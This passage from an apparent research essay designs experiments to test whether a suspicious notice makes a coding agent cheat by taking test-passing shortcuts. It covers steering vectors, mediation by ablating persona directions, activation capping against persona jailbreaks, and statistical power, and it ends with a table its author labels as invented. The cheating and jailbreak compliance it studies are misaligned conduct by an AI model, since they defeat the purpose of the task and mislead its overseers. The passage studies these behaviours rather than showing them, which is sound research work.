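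| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained to imitate prompts, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained to imitate prompts, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

A simple difference of means may therefore be too crude for a fair comparison with a notice. The trained vectors are better, but the experimenter must train them on unrelated prompts, such as the biographies, because a vector trained to imitate the suspicious notice would reproduce its effects whatever their cause.

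A short notice may be easier to imitate with steering than a long one. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, changing the activation of one existing token can have exactly the same effect on an attention head's output as adding a token to the prompt. The proof holds the rest of the context fixed, and in tests the match was generally less accurate for longer prompts. In the paper's behavioural tests, steering briefly from the last token of the prompt often kept much of the effect of continuous steering and did less damage to the model's other abilities. Brief steering is also more like a notice, because the agent reads the notice once, before it starts work.

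In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the clearest warning that a persona prompt and a steering vector can change the same behaviour in different ways. They made vectors for three parts of an empathetic reply: acknowledging feelings, interpreting the person's situation and asking questions about it. Steering along each vector raised the score for that part in all three models they tested.

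They also gave the models short persona prompts. One of these, "You are a cynical person," lowered the score for acknowledging feelings by up to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 2, but barely moved the activations along the matching vector. On average, the three vectors together accounted for only 2.6% to 3.1% of the squared size of the change a persona prompt made to the activations.

Prompting and steering could still affect the score in the same way. A persona prompt also changes style, vocabulary and much else unrelated to empathy, so a small share of the total change might still affect the score. The share is also well above the roughly 0.07% that three random directions would capture on average in Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096-dimensional activations. But direct steering in Llama and Mistral moved the score and the activations together, and most persona prompts did not. The prompts therefore probably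 changed the score largely by some other means.

The corner-cutter's biography is the best benchmark for the coding agent. If only 3% of the change the biography causes lies along the persona vector, a 3% share for the notice is no reason to suspect that the notice works differently. If the biography's share is much larger than the notice's, the notice probably doesn't work by making the agent represent that character.

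The empathy vectors also had side effects. In Llama, steering towards more questions raised the score for questions by 0.57 but lowered the score for acknowledging feelings by 0.225. Two of the three pairs of vectors pointed in partly opposite directions. Ha and colleagues removed from each vector the part it shared with the other two and steered with what was left. In Llama, this preserved the effect on acknowledging feelings but only 84% of the effect on questions and 50% of the effect on interpretation. An experimenter could likewise remove from the persona vector the part it shares with the emotion vectors. If the rest of the persona vector still reproduced the notice's profile, emotion would be a less likely explanation.

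Shih and colleagues show that steering can succeed without putting the model into the state that a prompt would. They studied two simple tasks, changing verbs to the past tense in Qwen and translating English into Spanish in Llama. For each task, they measured how far the activation shifted between a prompt with correct examples and one with shuffled answers. The steering vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical shift in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The vectors had very little effect when the researchers shrank them to the length of the typical shift.

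Shih and colleagues chose settings where steering was especially effective, so these ratios may not be typical. Still, anyone comparing a notice with a vector should report the size of the steering relative to the change the notice makes. If the steering has to be many times larger, a matching profile is weaker evidence that the notice and the vector change behaviour by the same route.

### When the comparison fails

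The most serious mistake is to extract the steering vector from the same prompts whose effects are being tested, which makes the test circular. If the experimenter subtracts activations under the trusting prompt from those under the suspicious one, the vector contains everything that differs between the prompts, including any implied request, emotion or surface wording. Steering with it may reproduce all of the suspicious prompt's effects on behaviour, but we would expect that whether the prompt works through an inferred character or in almost any other way.

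The format of the texts can cause a milder version of the problem. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares vectors made from the same data with different types of prompt. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. So the persona vector could partly represent the format, such as answering multiple-choice questions. Making several vectors from different formats and checking that they produce similar profiles guards against this.

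Very different vectors can have the same effect, so the vectors don't need to be similar to each other. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) proves this for weak steering. If some direction v₀ has no effect on the output, then d and d + v₀ produce the same behaviour, and there are usually infinitely many such directions. Successful steering therefore can't show that d is the model's one true representation of the character.

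Too much steering can make a trait less visible and the output less coherent. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. As the strength increased, a trait typically became more visible and then less visible, while coherence fell throughout. Averaged over all their trials, coherence was 49 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting.

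In Bigelow and colleagues' yes-or-no tests, very strong steering pushed the model's answers towards 50%, even after many examples. The same effect could easily distort the results of the coding experiment. If the agent must choose between a shortcut and an honest repair, and normally takes the shortcut 12.5% of the time, an incoherent agent that chooses at random will seem to cheat much more. Steering in the opposite direction is a good check, because a working persona vector should then reduce cheating, while a breakdown would still push the rate towards 50%. The experimenter could also follow Mukherjee and colleagues, who discarded any test in which at least 25% of responses were degenerate, for example incoherent or severely repetitive.

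How well steering works also depends on the character. Bas and Novak found that for personality traits, steering was about as good as prompting, with an average score of 90.8 against 87.9. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1, perhaps because a vector can't supply biographical knowledge that isn't already active. A vector for carelessness is therefore more likely to work than one for a particular engineer with a life story. The size of the gap between the two sets of texts had almost no correlation with how well steering worked.

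Some models hardly respond to steering. Bigelow and colleagues found no clear effect in Phi-4-mini, and in the models that did respond, steering usually worked at only one or a few layers. The experimenter should try several layers, using different tasks from those in the final comparison. If none of the layers work, the model may not represent the character as a simple direction, or the vector may be bad.

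The biographies help to interpret such a failure. If the corner-cutter's biography increases cheating but the vector doesn't, the problem is probably the vector, and we can't conclude anything about the notice from the comparison. If neither the biography nor the vector increases cheating, even though the vector makes the agent careless in other work, this agent's cheating may not depend much on its character. Persona inference is then a less likely explanation for the notice's effect.

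## Testing whether the effect passes through the persona representation

A more direct test than steering is to keep the suspicious notice in the prompt, prevent the model's representation of the character from changing, and measure how much of the extra cheating remains.

A probe only reads the representation. If a probe for carelessness gives a higher reading whenever the notice is present, the model evidently represents something that changes with the notice, but the agent's decision may not depend on it. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, a probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with Gemma 3 27B's actual preferences, and steering along the same direction moved the model's choices by 94 percentage points. In Qwen 3.5 122B, the correlation was higher, at 0.95, but steering moved choices by only 6 points. However, the Qwen test was a small pilot with ten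 pairs of tasks, and single-direction steering tends to be weaker in models of its type, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) describes the usual aim of mediation analysis as finding how much of an effect went through the mediator and how much went other ways. The standard definitions come from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), first published in 2001. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto build on them in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010).

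Let n be the neutral prompt and s the suspicious one. M(n) and M(s) are the persona readings under each prompt, which measure how far the model's activations extend along the persona direction. Y(s, M(n)) is the cheating rate under the suspicious prompt when the experimenter holds the persona reading at its value under the neutral prompt.

total effect = Y(s, M(s)) − Y(n, M(n))

direct effect = Y(s, M(n)) − Y(n, M(n))

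indirect effect = Y(s, M(s)) − Y(s, M(n))

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Here is a hypothetical example with a harsher notice than before:

| Prompt | Cheating with the neutral persona reading | Cheating with the suspicious persona reading |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10% | 11% |
| Suspicious | 28% | 30% |

Suspicion raises cheating by 20 percentage points, from 10% to 30%. With the persona reading held at its neutral value, suspicion still raises cheating by 18 points. The indirect effect is the other 2 points, or 10% of the total effect.

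The top row gives a second version of the indirect effect, in which inserting the suspicious reading into the neutral prompt raises cheating by only 1 point. Imai and colleagues define an indirect effect for each condition because a mediator may matter more in one condition than in the other.

These quantities are hard to measure in people. Pearl's example is a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin. To find the drug's direct effect, researchers would have to give each treated patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug, so they would need to observe each patient both with and without it. With a language model, the experimenter can run both prompts from the same starting state, record the persona reading from one run, and impose it on the other.

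The direct effect can also depend on the value at which the experimenter holds the mediator. Pearl describes a drug that helps a patient only in combination with aspirin, which the patient takes only when treated. The drug has no direct effect if aspirin is held at its untreated level of zero, but it does if the patient gets the same nonzero dose in both conditions. Removing the persona direction is like choosing an arbitrary dose, because it sets the reading to zero with both prompts, and perhaps neither prompt would ever produce that reading.

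So if suspicion normally raises cheating by 20 points, and by 18 after removal of the persona direction, removal has cut the effect by 10%. That figure is the share mediated by the inferred character only under several conditions:

- The direction represents the character, and no other part of the model holds the same information.
- Removing it changes nothing else that affects cheating.
- The rest of the notice's effect is the same whatever the persona reading. A notice that made only corner-cutters resentful would break this condition.
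- The model responds to an edited reading as it would to the same reading produced by a prompt. Imai and colleagues state this assumption for mediators in general.

Checking whether wordings with higher persona readings also produce more cheating is a weak substitute for editing activations. Imai and colleagues show this weakness with a 1997 experiment on news framing. The 136 students in the experiment watched newscasts that were identical except for the last story, which presented a Ku Klux Klan rally either as a free speech issue or as a threat to public order. Students who saw the public-order version rated public order as more important (5.43 against 4.75) and were less tolerant of the Klan on average (2.59 against 3.13), although the second difference could be chance.

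The researchers randomised the newscasts but not the attitudes. Conservative students may have cared more about public order and been more sympathetic to the Klan whichever newscast they saw, which would distort any estimate of how one attitude affected the other. Harshness could cause the same problem in the coding experiment. If harsher wordings raise the persona reading and separately make the agent desperate enough to cheat, the reading will predict cheating even if it has no effect on the agent's behaviour. Setting the reading directly removes this source of error.

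### Removing, resetting and inserting

Let h be an activation and u the persona direction, scaled to a length of one. The reading is h·u, the extent of h along u. Ablation removes it:

h′ = h − (h·u) u

Resetting replaces it with a chosen value m:

h′ = h − (h·u − m) u

If the reading is 5 under suspicion and 3 with the neutral prompt, ablation subtracts 5 and resetting subtracts only 2. Resetting is therefore gentler and closer to the definition of a direct effect. Copying an activation, or part of one, from one run into another is called patching. The full procedure has six steps:

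1. Find the persona direction and the layers to edit, using tasks that will not appear in the final test.
2. Run the neutral and suspicious prompts unedited, and record the persona readings.
3. Keep the suspicious prompt and reset the persona reading to its neutral value. Also try removing the direction with both prompts.
4. Keep the neutral prompt and insert the reading recorded under suspicion.
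5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with several random directions, changing the activations by the same amount.
6. Check that the edited model is still as good at ordinary work.

In the fifth step, simply removing a random direction may change the activations much less than removing the persona direction, because activations usually have only a small component along a random direction. This would make the control too easy to pass.

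Once two runs produce different text, the experimenter can no longer compare their activations token by token. They can compare average readings instead, or measure the log odds of the shortcut at one fixed point in a prewritten log, as in the comparison of base and chat models.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) is a good example of these checks. Armstrong studied how a model's answer to one question about a subject, such as whether chess is a sport, affects its answer to another question about the same subject. He fixed the first answer as "Yes" or "No" in 22 open-weight models and measured the change in the log odds of the second answer. He then found a direction using half of the subjects and tested it on the other half. Ablating this direction left at most 17% of the effect in every model. In the 19 instruction-tuned models, ablating a random direction left 75% to 106%.

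Two more tests confirmed that the edits worked as intended. Patching in the entire difference between "Yes" and "No" at the model's input reproduced 99.6% to 101.1% of the effect, and removing the entire difference at every layer left almost none. The coding experiment can include the same tests, using its trusting and suspicious sentences, which differ in only one word ("trust" or "doubt"). If patching everything that differs doesn't reproduce the effect, there is a mistake in the code.

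Armstrong also found that ablation can badly damage a model if it is applied to the first token, where many models concentrate unusually large activations. In Gemma 2 27B, it raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, by 1,440%. With the first token left alone, the increase was 10%, and it was at most 1.3% in the other 18 instruction-tuned models. Even then, two models changed many of their answers to questions asked in isolation. A coding experiment should therefore measure how often the edited agent can repair easier functions honestly, as well as its scores on general tests. An agent that has become worse at programming may cheat more because it can't do the repair, or less because it can't write the shortcut.

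The same direction can also have different effects under different prompts. In one Qwen model, changing only the system prompt reversed how the attention heads responded to Armstrong's direction. Steps 3 and 4 could likewise give very different results, so the experimenter should report both.

Resetting a whole layer can set an upper limit on the effect of resetting one direction in it. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) resets whole layers to their activations without a system prompt, starting with the five layers that the prompt changed most. If resetting a whole layer under the suspicious notice doesn't reduce cheating, resetting one direction in that layer is unlikely to. As a control, the study resets the five layers that the prompt changed least, but those edits are much smaller. Random edits of the same size as the main ones would be a fairer comparison.

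*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calculates a mediated share for steering. It adds a steering vector at one layer, then subtracts the resulting change in the activations at a later layer:

mediated fraction = (effect without blocking − effect with blocking) / effect without blocking

Blocking the change at any of the middle layers removed essentially the whole effect. This is unsurprising because the block removed everything the vector had changed at that layer, whereas a persona test would subtract only the part along the persona direction. The study treats the fraction as reliable only when the unblocked effect is large, which is sensible because dividing by a small, noisy effect can produce almost any value. A notice that raises cheating by 4.3 points is probably too weak for this test.

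### Truth probes that followed a persona

Ghosh (2026) shows that a probe can be misleading in the LessWrong forum post *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*. Ghosh told Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to take on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500. The models then affirmed 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. Truth probes also rated the falsehoods as more true under the persona.

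When Ghosh removed the truth directions, the persona's effect fell by only 0% to 13%. If a persona had raised the share of falsehoods the models affirmed from 5% to 65%, for example, at least 52 of the 60 extra percentage points would have remained. This suggests that the persona did not work mainly by changing what the models represented as true.

The probes might have been applied to the wrong part of the text, so Ghosh also tried one at the position where the model gives its answer. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when they were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

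These results are evidence against one way the persona could change the answers, in which the model first comes to represent the falsehood as true. They are not evidence against persona inference itself, because the persona clearly did change the answers. Ghosh concludes that some other feature produced by the persona is responsible for the change.

Sturgeon and colleagues, by contrast, found that a prompt naming a historical figure barely changed their truth probes' outputs. They compared falsehoods the figure would have believed with falsehoods on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. This strict comparison may partly explain why the two studies' results differ, but both suggest that a model can voice a persona's false beliefs without relying on its own representation of truth.

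Ghosh is fairly confident that the persona affects answers but less sure how. Ghosh tested only linear probes, so a nonlinear representation of truth could still mediate more of the effect.

### Capping the Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* provides stronger evidence that a persona representation can influence behaviour. Lu and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. They averaged the activations for the default Assistant and subtracted the average for the roles the model fully adopted. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how much the model resembles its default Assistant.

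The researchers used the axis to study persona drift, in which a model gradually stops behaving like the Assistant. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, all three models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message predicted the model's next position on the axis well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but not how far it had moved since its previous reply.

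Drift also predicted harm to some extent. The model first answered a harmless question in an assigned role, then received a harmful request. The further its first answer was from the Assistant, the more often it complied with the request, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But the demon role gave more harmful answers than the angel role, even though the two were about equally far from the Assistant.

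To test whether the position on the axis affected harm, the researchers used activation capping, which despite its name sets a minimum:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to a length of one, and τ is the minimum reading. If τ is 10, the formula raises a reading of 6 to 10 and leaves a reading of 12 unchanged. In the best setting, τ was the 25th percentile of the readings in the role experiment, close to the average for the ordinary Assistant. The cap was applied at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

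Capping cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In replayed conversations, it also stopped Qwen from reinforcing a simulated user's delusions and Llama from encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

This is good evidence that persona drift contributes to harmful behaviour. The models gave harmful answers to 65% to 89% of the jailbreaks, but to at most 4.5% of the same requests without a jailbreak, so nearly all the harm was due to the jailbreaks. But the result doesn't show that the persona mediated 60% of their effect, since the researchers chose the setting partly because it reduced harm, and the cap may also suppress harmful answers in other ways. In one conversation, capped Qwen still took on the role of a broker who helped with insider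 trading, but it refused harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives. The cap seems to have affected how the character behaved more than whether the model played it.

The result doesn't show how a suspicious notice works, because these jailbreaks told the model to adopt a character, whereas the notice only hints at one. Coding also tends to keep models near the Assistant end of the axis. A careful engineer and a corner-cutter may both be near that end, just as the angel and the demon were equally far from it. Capping could therefore leave the notice's effect intact even if persona inference caused all of it. The coding experiment needs a direction that separates the engineer from the corner-cutter.

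A cap also needs calibrating for the prompts in the experiment. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that minimum readings based on English did not transfer to other languages. If a model's normal reading in another language is below the English minimum, the cap will alter its activations even when the model hasn't drifted. Long coding logs could cause the same problem if the experimenter set the minimum using short questions.

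### When removal has no effect

If resetting the persona direction leaves the notice's effect intact, the character may be irrelevant, or the edit may not have removed all the information about it. Later tokens can recover that information by attending to the prompt again. In *As X, Do Y*, Xu (2026) gave a small model descriptions of eight characters and checked whether its answers used phrases typical of each character, such as "single point of failure" for an engineer. At least one phrase appeared in 16 of 24 answers with the description and in 1 of 24 without it. When Xu subtracted the description's effect from one layer at the last token of the prompt, the phrases still appeared in 15 of 24 answers.

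Insertion also failed. Copying the complete activation from that position into a prompt without the description closed only about 13% of the gap between the two prompts' predictions, and editing more layers did not help. Xu concludes that the character's influence is spread across the prompt's tokens. An experimenter should therefore edit the tokens of the notice and all later tokens, across a range of layers.

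The model may also represent the character in several directions. In the preference study, removing the vector changed only 1% to 2% of Gemma's choices, even at the layer where steering worked best, while removing random directions changed up to a quarter of them. The researchers' simplest explanation is that many other directions contribute to a choice. They also found a second direction that tracked different personas' preferences almost as well as the first (a median correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.58). Removing several directions together would be a stronger test, and the control should then remove the same number of random directions.

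Facts are spread out in much the same way. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A character could be at least as widely distributed. Lu and colleagues add that parts of the Assistant persona may be nonlinear, or stored in the model's weights without appearing explicitly in its activations. Something similar may explain why Balasubramanian could not reduce an identity gap by removing a gender direction.

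Removing a persona direction sometimes works, but the result can depend on which direction is removed. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) studied a Qwen2.5 model that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own persona direction cut its misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%, while removing random directions left them near 22%. Removing a direction taken from a different kind of harmful training did not remove the behaviour. If removing a direction found in a different setting has no effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the behaviour doesn't pass through the persona representation.

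The corner-cutter's biography is a positive control. Suppose the biography raises cheating by 40 points, and resetting the persona direction reduces that increase to 5 points. If the same edit reduces the notice's effect only from 20 points to 18, the notice probably works mainly through something other than the character. But if the biography still raises cheating by 38 points after the edit, the edit has failed to remove the character, and the result for the notice is uninformative. Some doubt would remain even in the first case, because a model might store a stated character differently from an implied one.

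### When removal works for the wrong reason

Removing a persona vector can reduce the notice's effect even if the character had nothing to do with it. *Steering at the Source* (2026) points out that these vectors usually come from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Information about knowledge, truthfulness and much else is mixed together there, so a persona vector can easily include some of it. The study instead looks for the attention heads that produce the persona, which may allow a more precise edit.

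Refusal is an obvious contaminant. Steering Gemma along the preference vector raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 95% under an evil persona, and the same steering produced 45% compliance under the Assistant. Suppose that removing a supposed persona direction simply makes the coding agent more reluctant to do anything dubious, as in this hypothetical example:

| | Cheating with neutral notice | Cheating with suspicious notice | Difference in points | Difference in log odds |
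|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 10% | 30% | 20 | 1.35 |
| After removal | 2% | 6% | 4 | 1.14 |

Removal cuts the notice's effect by 80% in percentage points but only 16% in log odds. The first figure looks like strong mediation, but the two differ because the agent now cheats much less with either notice. An experimenter who looked only at the change in the suspicious column would miss that cheating fell with both notices.

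The trait profile can also be used to check what the direction represents. If it represents a corner-cutter, inserting the suspicious reading into the neutral prompt should also make the agent less likely to reread its reports, whereas merely weakening refusal shouldn't affect rereading.

Emotion is harder to separate from character. When Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis with traits instead of roles, the main direction ran from "calm" and "conscientious" to "bitter" and "mercurial". Resetting the model's activations along such a direction could make the agent both calmer and more careful.

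The order of events may help show whether the notice causes desperation directly or suggests a corner-cutting character who then becomes desperate. If it works through the character, resetting the persona reading should also lower the "desperate" reading in later layers, while resetting the "desperate" reading should leave the earlier persona reading unchanged. If the notice causes desperation directly, resetting the persona reading should leave the "desperate" reading high. This test works only if the two directions don't overlap, because otherwise resetting one also changes the other. The experimenter should first remove the part they share, as Ha and colleagues did with their empathy vectors.

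## Running the study and reading its results

In the running example, a suspicious notice raises cheating from 12.5% to 16.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 1,050 independent runs with each notice. The standard approximation is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n is the number of runs needed in each arm, and p₁ and p₂ are the two cheating rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, called power. Halving the difference between p₁ and p₂ roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

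Many of the tests compare two tone effects, such as the effect of the original notice and its effect when the prompt says a script picked it at random. The difference between two effects, called an interaction, combines the noise from four cheating rates instead of two, so detecting an interaction of 4.3 points takes about 2,000 runs in each of four arms. If the sentence about the random choice only halved the tone effect, each arm would need about 8,000 runs.

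Finding a significant effect with the original notice but not with the random one doesn't show that the notices have different effects. If the first effect is 4 points and the second is 3, the difference between them may well be due to chance.

Strengthening the notice usually takes fewer resources than adding runs. If the notice had a likelihood ratio of 10 instead of 3, it would raise cheating to 27.2%, and about 110 independent runs with each notice would be enough to detect the rise.

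### Why repeated runs of one wording are not enough

Repeated runs of one wording all share that wording's peculiarities, so they are not independent evidence about suspicion in general. Biologists who play recorded calls to monkeys have the same problem. According to *Bioacoustic Field Research*, playing two calls to 40 animals supports a conclusion about those two calls, but not about the types of call they are supposed to represent.

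A prompt's wording can greatly affect a model's answers even when the meaning stays the same. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, asked GPT-4 how often the word "mango" appeared in a list of 15 items. Over 500 runs of each wording, it answered correctly 61% of the time when the question came before the list and 89% of the time when the list came first. An experimenter who had tried only the first wording would have reported 61% with a margin of error of about 4 points.

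In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Ball and colleagues illustrate it by imagining a task that people do equally well with nouns and verbs. One researcher happens to choose easy nouns, tests many people and finds a significant advantage for nouns. Another chooses different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Testing more people would make both researchers more confident, but it wouldn't correct their choice of words. Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* reports simulations in which tests of this kind produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases.

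The solution is to treat the wordings and coding tasks as random samples from all those the experimenter could have used. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, recommend mixed models, which estimate an average effect while allowing it to vary between items. For the coding agent, the model could be:

log odds of cheating = a + b t + (u_w + v_w t) + (r_k + s_k t)

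Here t is 1 for the suspicious notice and 0 for the neutral one, a is the baseline, and b is the average effect of suspicion. The terms u_w and v_w let the baseline and the effect of suspicion vary between matched pairs of wordings, w, and r_k and s_k do the same for coding tasks, k. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) provides code for a simpler version and advises adding terms like v_w and s_k when the condition varies within an item, as long as the software can still fit the model.

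The next formula shows what extra runs can and can't do. It covers only the wordings, but the same reasoning applies to tasks:

(standard error)² = τ²/W + σ²/(W K)

W is the number of wording pairs, K is the number of runs of each wording, τ is the standard deviation of the true effect across pairs, and σ² is the noise from run to run. Increasing K reduces only the second term. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general version for comparing models on a set of questions.

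Suppose τ is 5 percentage points and the experimenter can afford 1,050 runs with each notice:

| Wording pairs | Runs of each wording | Standard error | Chance of detecting a 4.3-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | About 88 | 2.1 points | About 50% |
| 50 | 21 | 1.7 points | About 70% |
| 1,050 | 1 | 1.5 points | 80% |

With a dozen pairs, the chance of detecting the effect would be just under 80% even with unlimited runs. A dozen is enough to test a strong notice, but not this one. With a single pair, as in WUJI's comparison of trust and threats, the experimenter can't estimate τ.

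Using a new wording for every run is the most efficient way to estimate the average effect. However, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that with only one output per prompt, researchers can't separate the effect of the wording from sampling noise. Running each of 50 wordings about 20 times is a good compromise.

Light edits of one sentence don't count as separate wordings. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) had an AI model write six paraphrases of each question in two of the study's three sets. Similarities between the answers to these paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, so Kaplan treated the question, not the paraphrase, as the independent unit. In two of Miller's three examples, accounting for related questions roughly doubled or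 tripled the standard error. A similar correction removed most of the interactions in an earlier version of Balasubramanian's study of financial advice.

Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its outputs are, is a poor way to reduce noise. Miller points out that this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the differences between questions, which repeated runs can't average out.

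### Showing that a route contributes nothing

If a tone effect is not significant, it may be zero, or the study may be too small to detect it. An equivalence test can distinguish these cases. The experimenter first chooses bounds, the smallest effects in either direction that would matter. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes the usual method, which tests whether the true effect is above the upper bound and then whether it is below the lower one. If the experimenter can reject both possibilities, the effect is small enough to ignore. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the bounds.

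Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the equivalence bounds in advance. The size of the effect that a proposed mechanism must explain can help researchers choose them. In an example from Tomek and colleagues, a drug halves a muscle's force, and a fall of about 0.3 pH units inside the muscle would be enough to explain this. Researchers could set the bounds at ±0.1 pH units. If the measured change fell within them, acidity could not fully explain the loss of force.

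The coding experiment can apply this test to the notice that a script picked at random. If persona inference explains the original 4.3-point effect, almost none of it should remain, so reasonable bounds are half the original effect, or about ±2.2 points. But with 1,050 runs per notice, the 90% interval extends about 2.4 points on each side of the estimate, so it couldn't fit within the bounds even if the estimate were exactly zero. The experimenter would need about 4,000 independent runs with each notice for an 80% chance of passing the test when the true effect is zero.

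An effect can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. If the interval includes both zero and effects outside the bounds, the experimenter should report the result as inconclusive.

A successful equivalence test shows equivalence only under the settings tested. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and measured how often the model declined chances to gain resources or influence. With reasoning on, its rate was within 3 points of that of a version trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, it declined 30 points less often. A notice in a prompt may not affect a model the way fine-tuning does, but the coding study should still test the agent with reasoning on and off.

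### Politeness and accuracy

A small set of questions can easily give misleading results, as research on politeness shows. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. It answered 80.8% correctly when the prompts were very polite and 84.8% when they were very rude, a difference of two questions.

Dobariya and Kumar ran the 50 questions ten times in each tone and compared the average accuracy of the runs. The difference was highly significant, but every run used the same questions, so the test showed only that the gap would probably recur with those questions and those insults, not that rudeness would help with other questions. If the whole gap came from two questions that GPT-4o got right only when insulted, a sign test across questions would give a p-value of 0.5.

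The gap almost disappeared in a follow-up, also called *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026). On the original 50 questions, GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite prompts and 82.6% with very rude ones. The researchers also tested four models on 570 questions from a standard benchmark:

| Model | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 81.3% | 81.2% | 79.3% |
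| GPT-5-nano | 80.3% | 82.4% | 78.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 72.6% | 70.9% | 67.0% | 64.2% |

Threats clearly lowered some models' scores, but no tone was best for all of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave effectively identical answers in all ten runs, so a test comparing runs would have made any gap between tones look like overwhelming evidence. For this model the researchers compared individual questions instead, and the 6.7-point loss under threats was still significant.

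*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested how tone affected three models' accuracy on 1,446 questions in six subjects, comparing results by question. Rudeness significantly reduced the accuracy of GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout in some humanities subjects, but Gemini 2.0 Flash was relatively insensitive to tone. When the researchers pooled the subjects, the effects shrank and most were no longer statistically significant.

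Results for the quality of longer answers are also mixed. For *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), Mehta, Saxena and colleagues collected 22,500 responses from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish. Politeness improved average quality by up to 11%, but the best style varied with the language and the model. Deferential prompts worked best in Hindi and assertive ones in Spanish.

Tone may change how a model answers without much affecting its accuracy. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) tested seven tones, using opening sentences of similar length. Across the tones, each model's accuracy varied by at most 3 percentage points, but its average answer was 13% to 44% shorter with the tone that produced the shortest answers than with the tone that produced the longest. GPT-4o wrote the least after the rude opening.

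However, that opening included an instruction not to "give any extra text", and the very rude one included a ban on "useless commentary". These instructions to be brief could explain why GPT-4o's answers were shorter. The study used only one wording per tone, so its results can't separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the rudeness.

### A complete study with invented results

Suppose the experimenter studies an open-weight coding agent whose base model is also available. The suspicious notice is the stronger one, which raises cheating by about 15 points, from 12.5% to 27.2%. The experimenter tells the agent in every prompt that an engineer will read each change. There are 50 wording pairs, and the experimenter runs each wording 20 times across many coding tasks, for 1,000 runs per condition. The margin of error for each tone effect is then about 4 points, and the experimenter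 has set equivalence bounds of ±5 points.

The controls have worked. The agent stops ignoring Test 7 when the prompt says that a script picked the warning about it at random, and the corner-cutter's biography greatly increases cheating. Blind readers have judged the suspicious notice to be as damaging to the agent's reputation as the kind notice about past shortcuts, and as hurtful as the harsh but uninformative notice.

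The table shows three patterns the study might find, using **invented results**. Each figure is the change in percentage points from the matching neutral notice. Every row except the last shows changes in cheating.

| Arm | Persona inference | Emotion-like state | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious notice, facts fixed | +15 | +15 | +15 |
| Same notice, picked at random | +1 | +10 | +5 |
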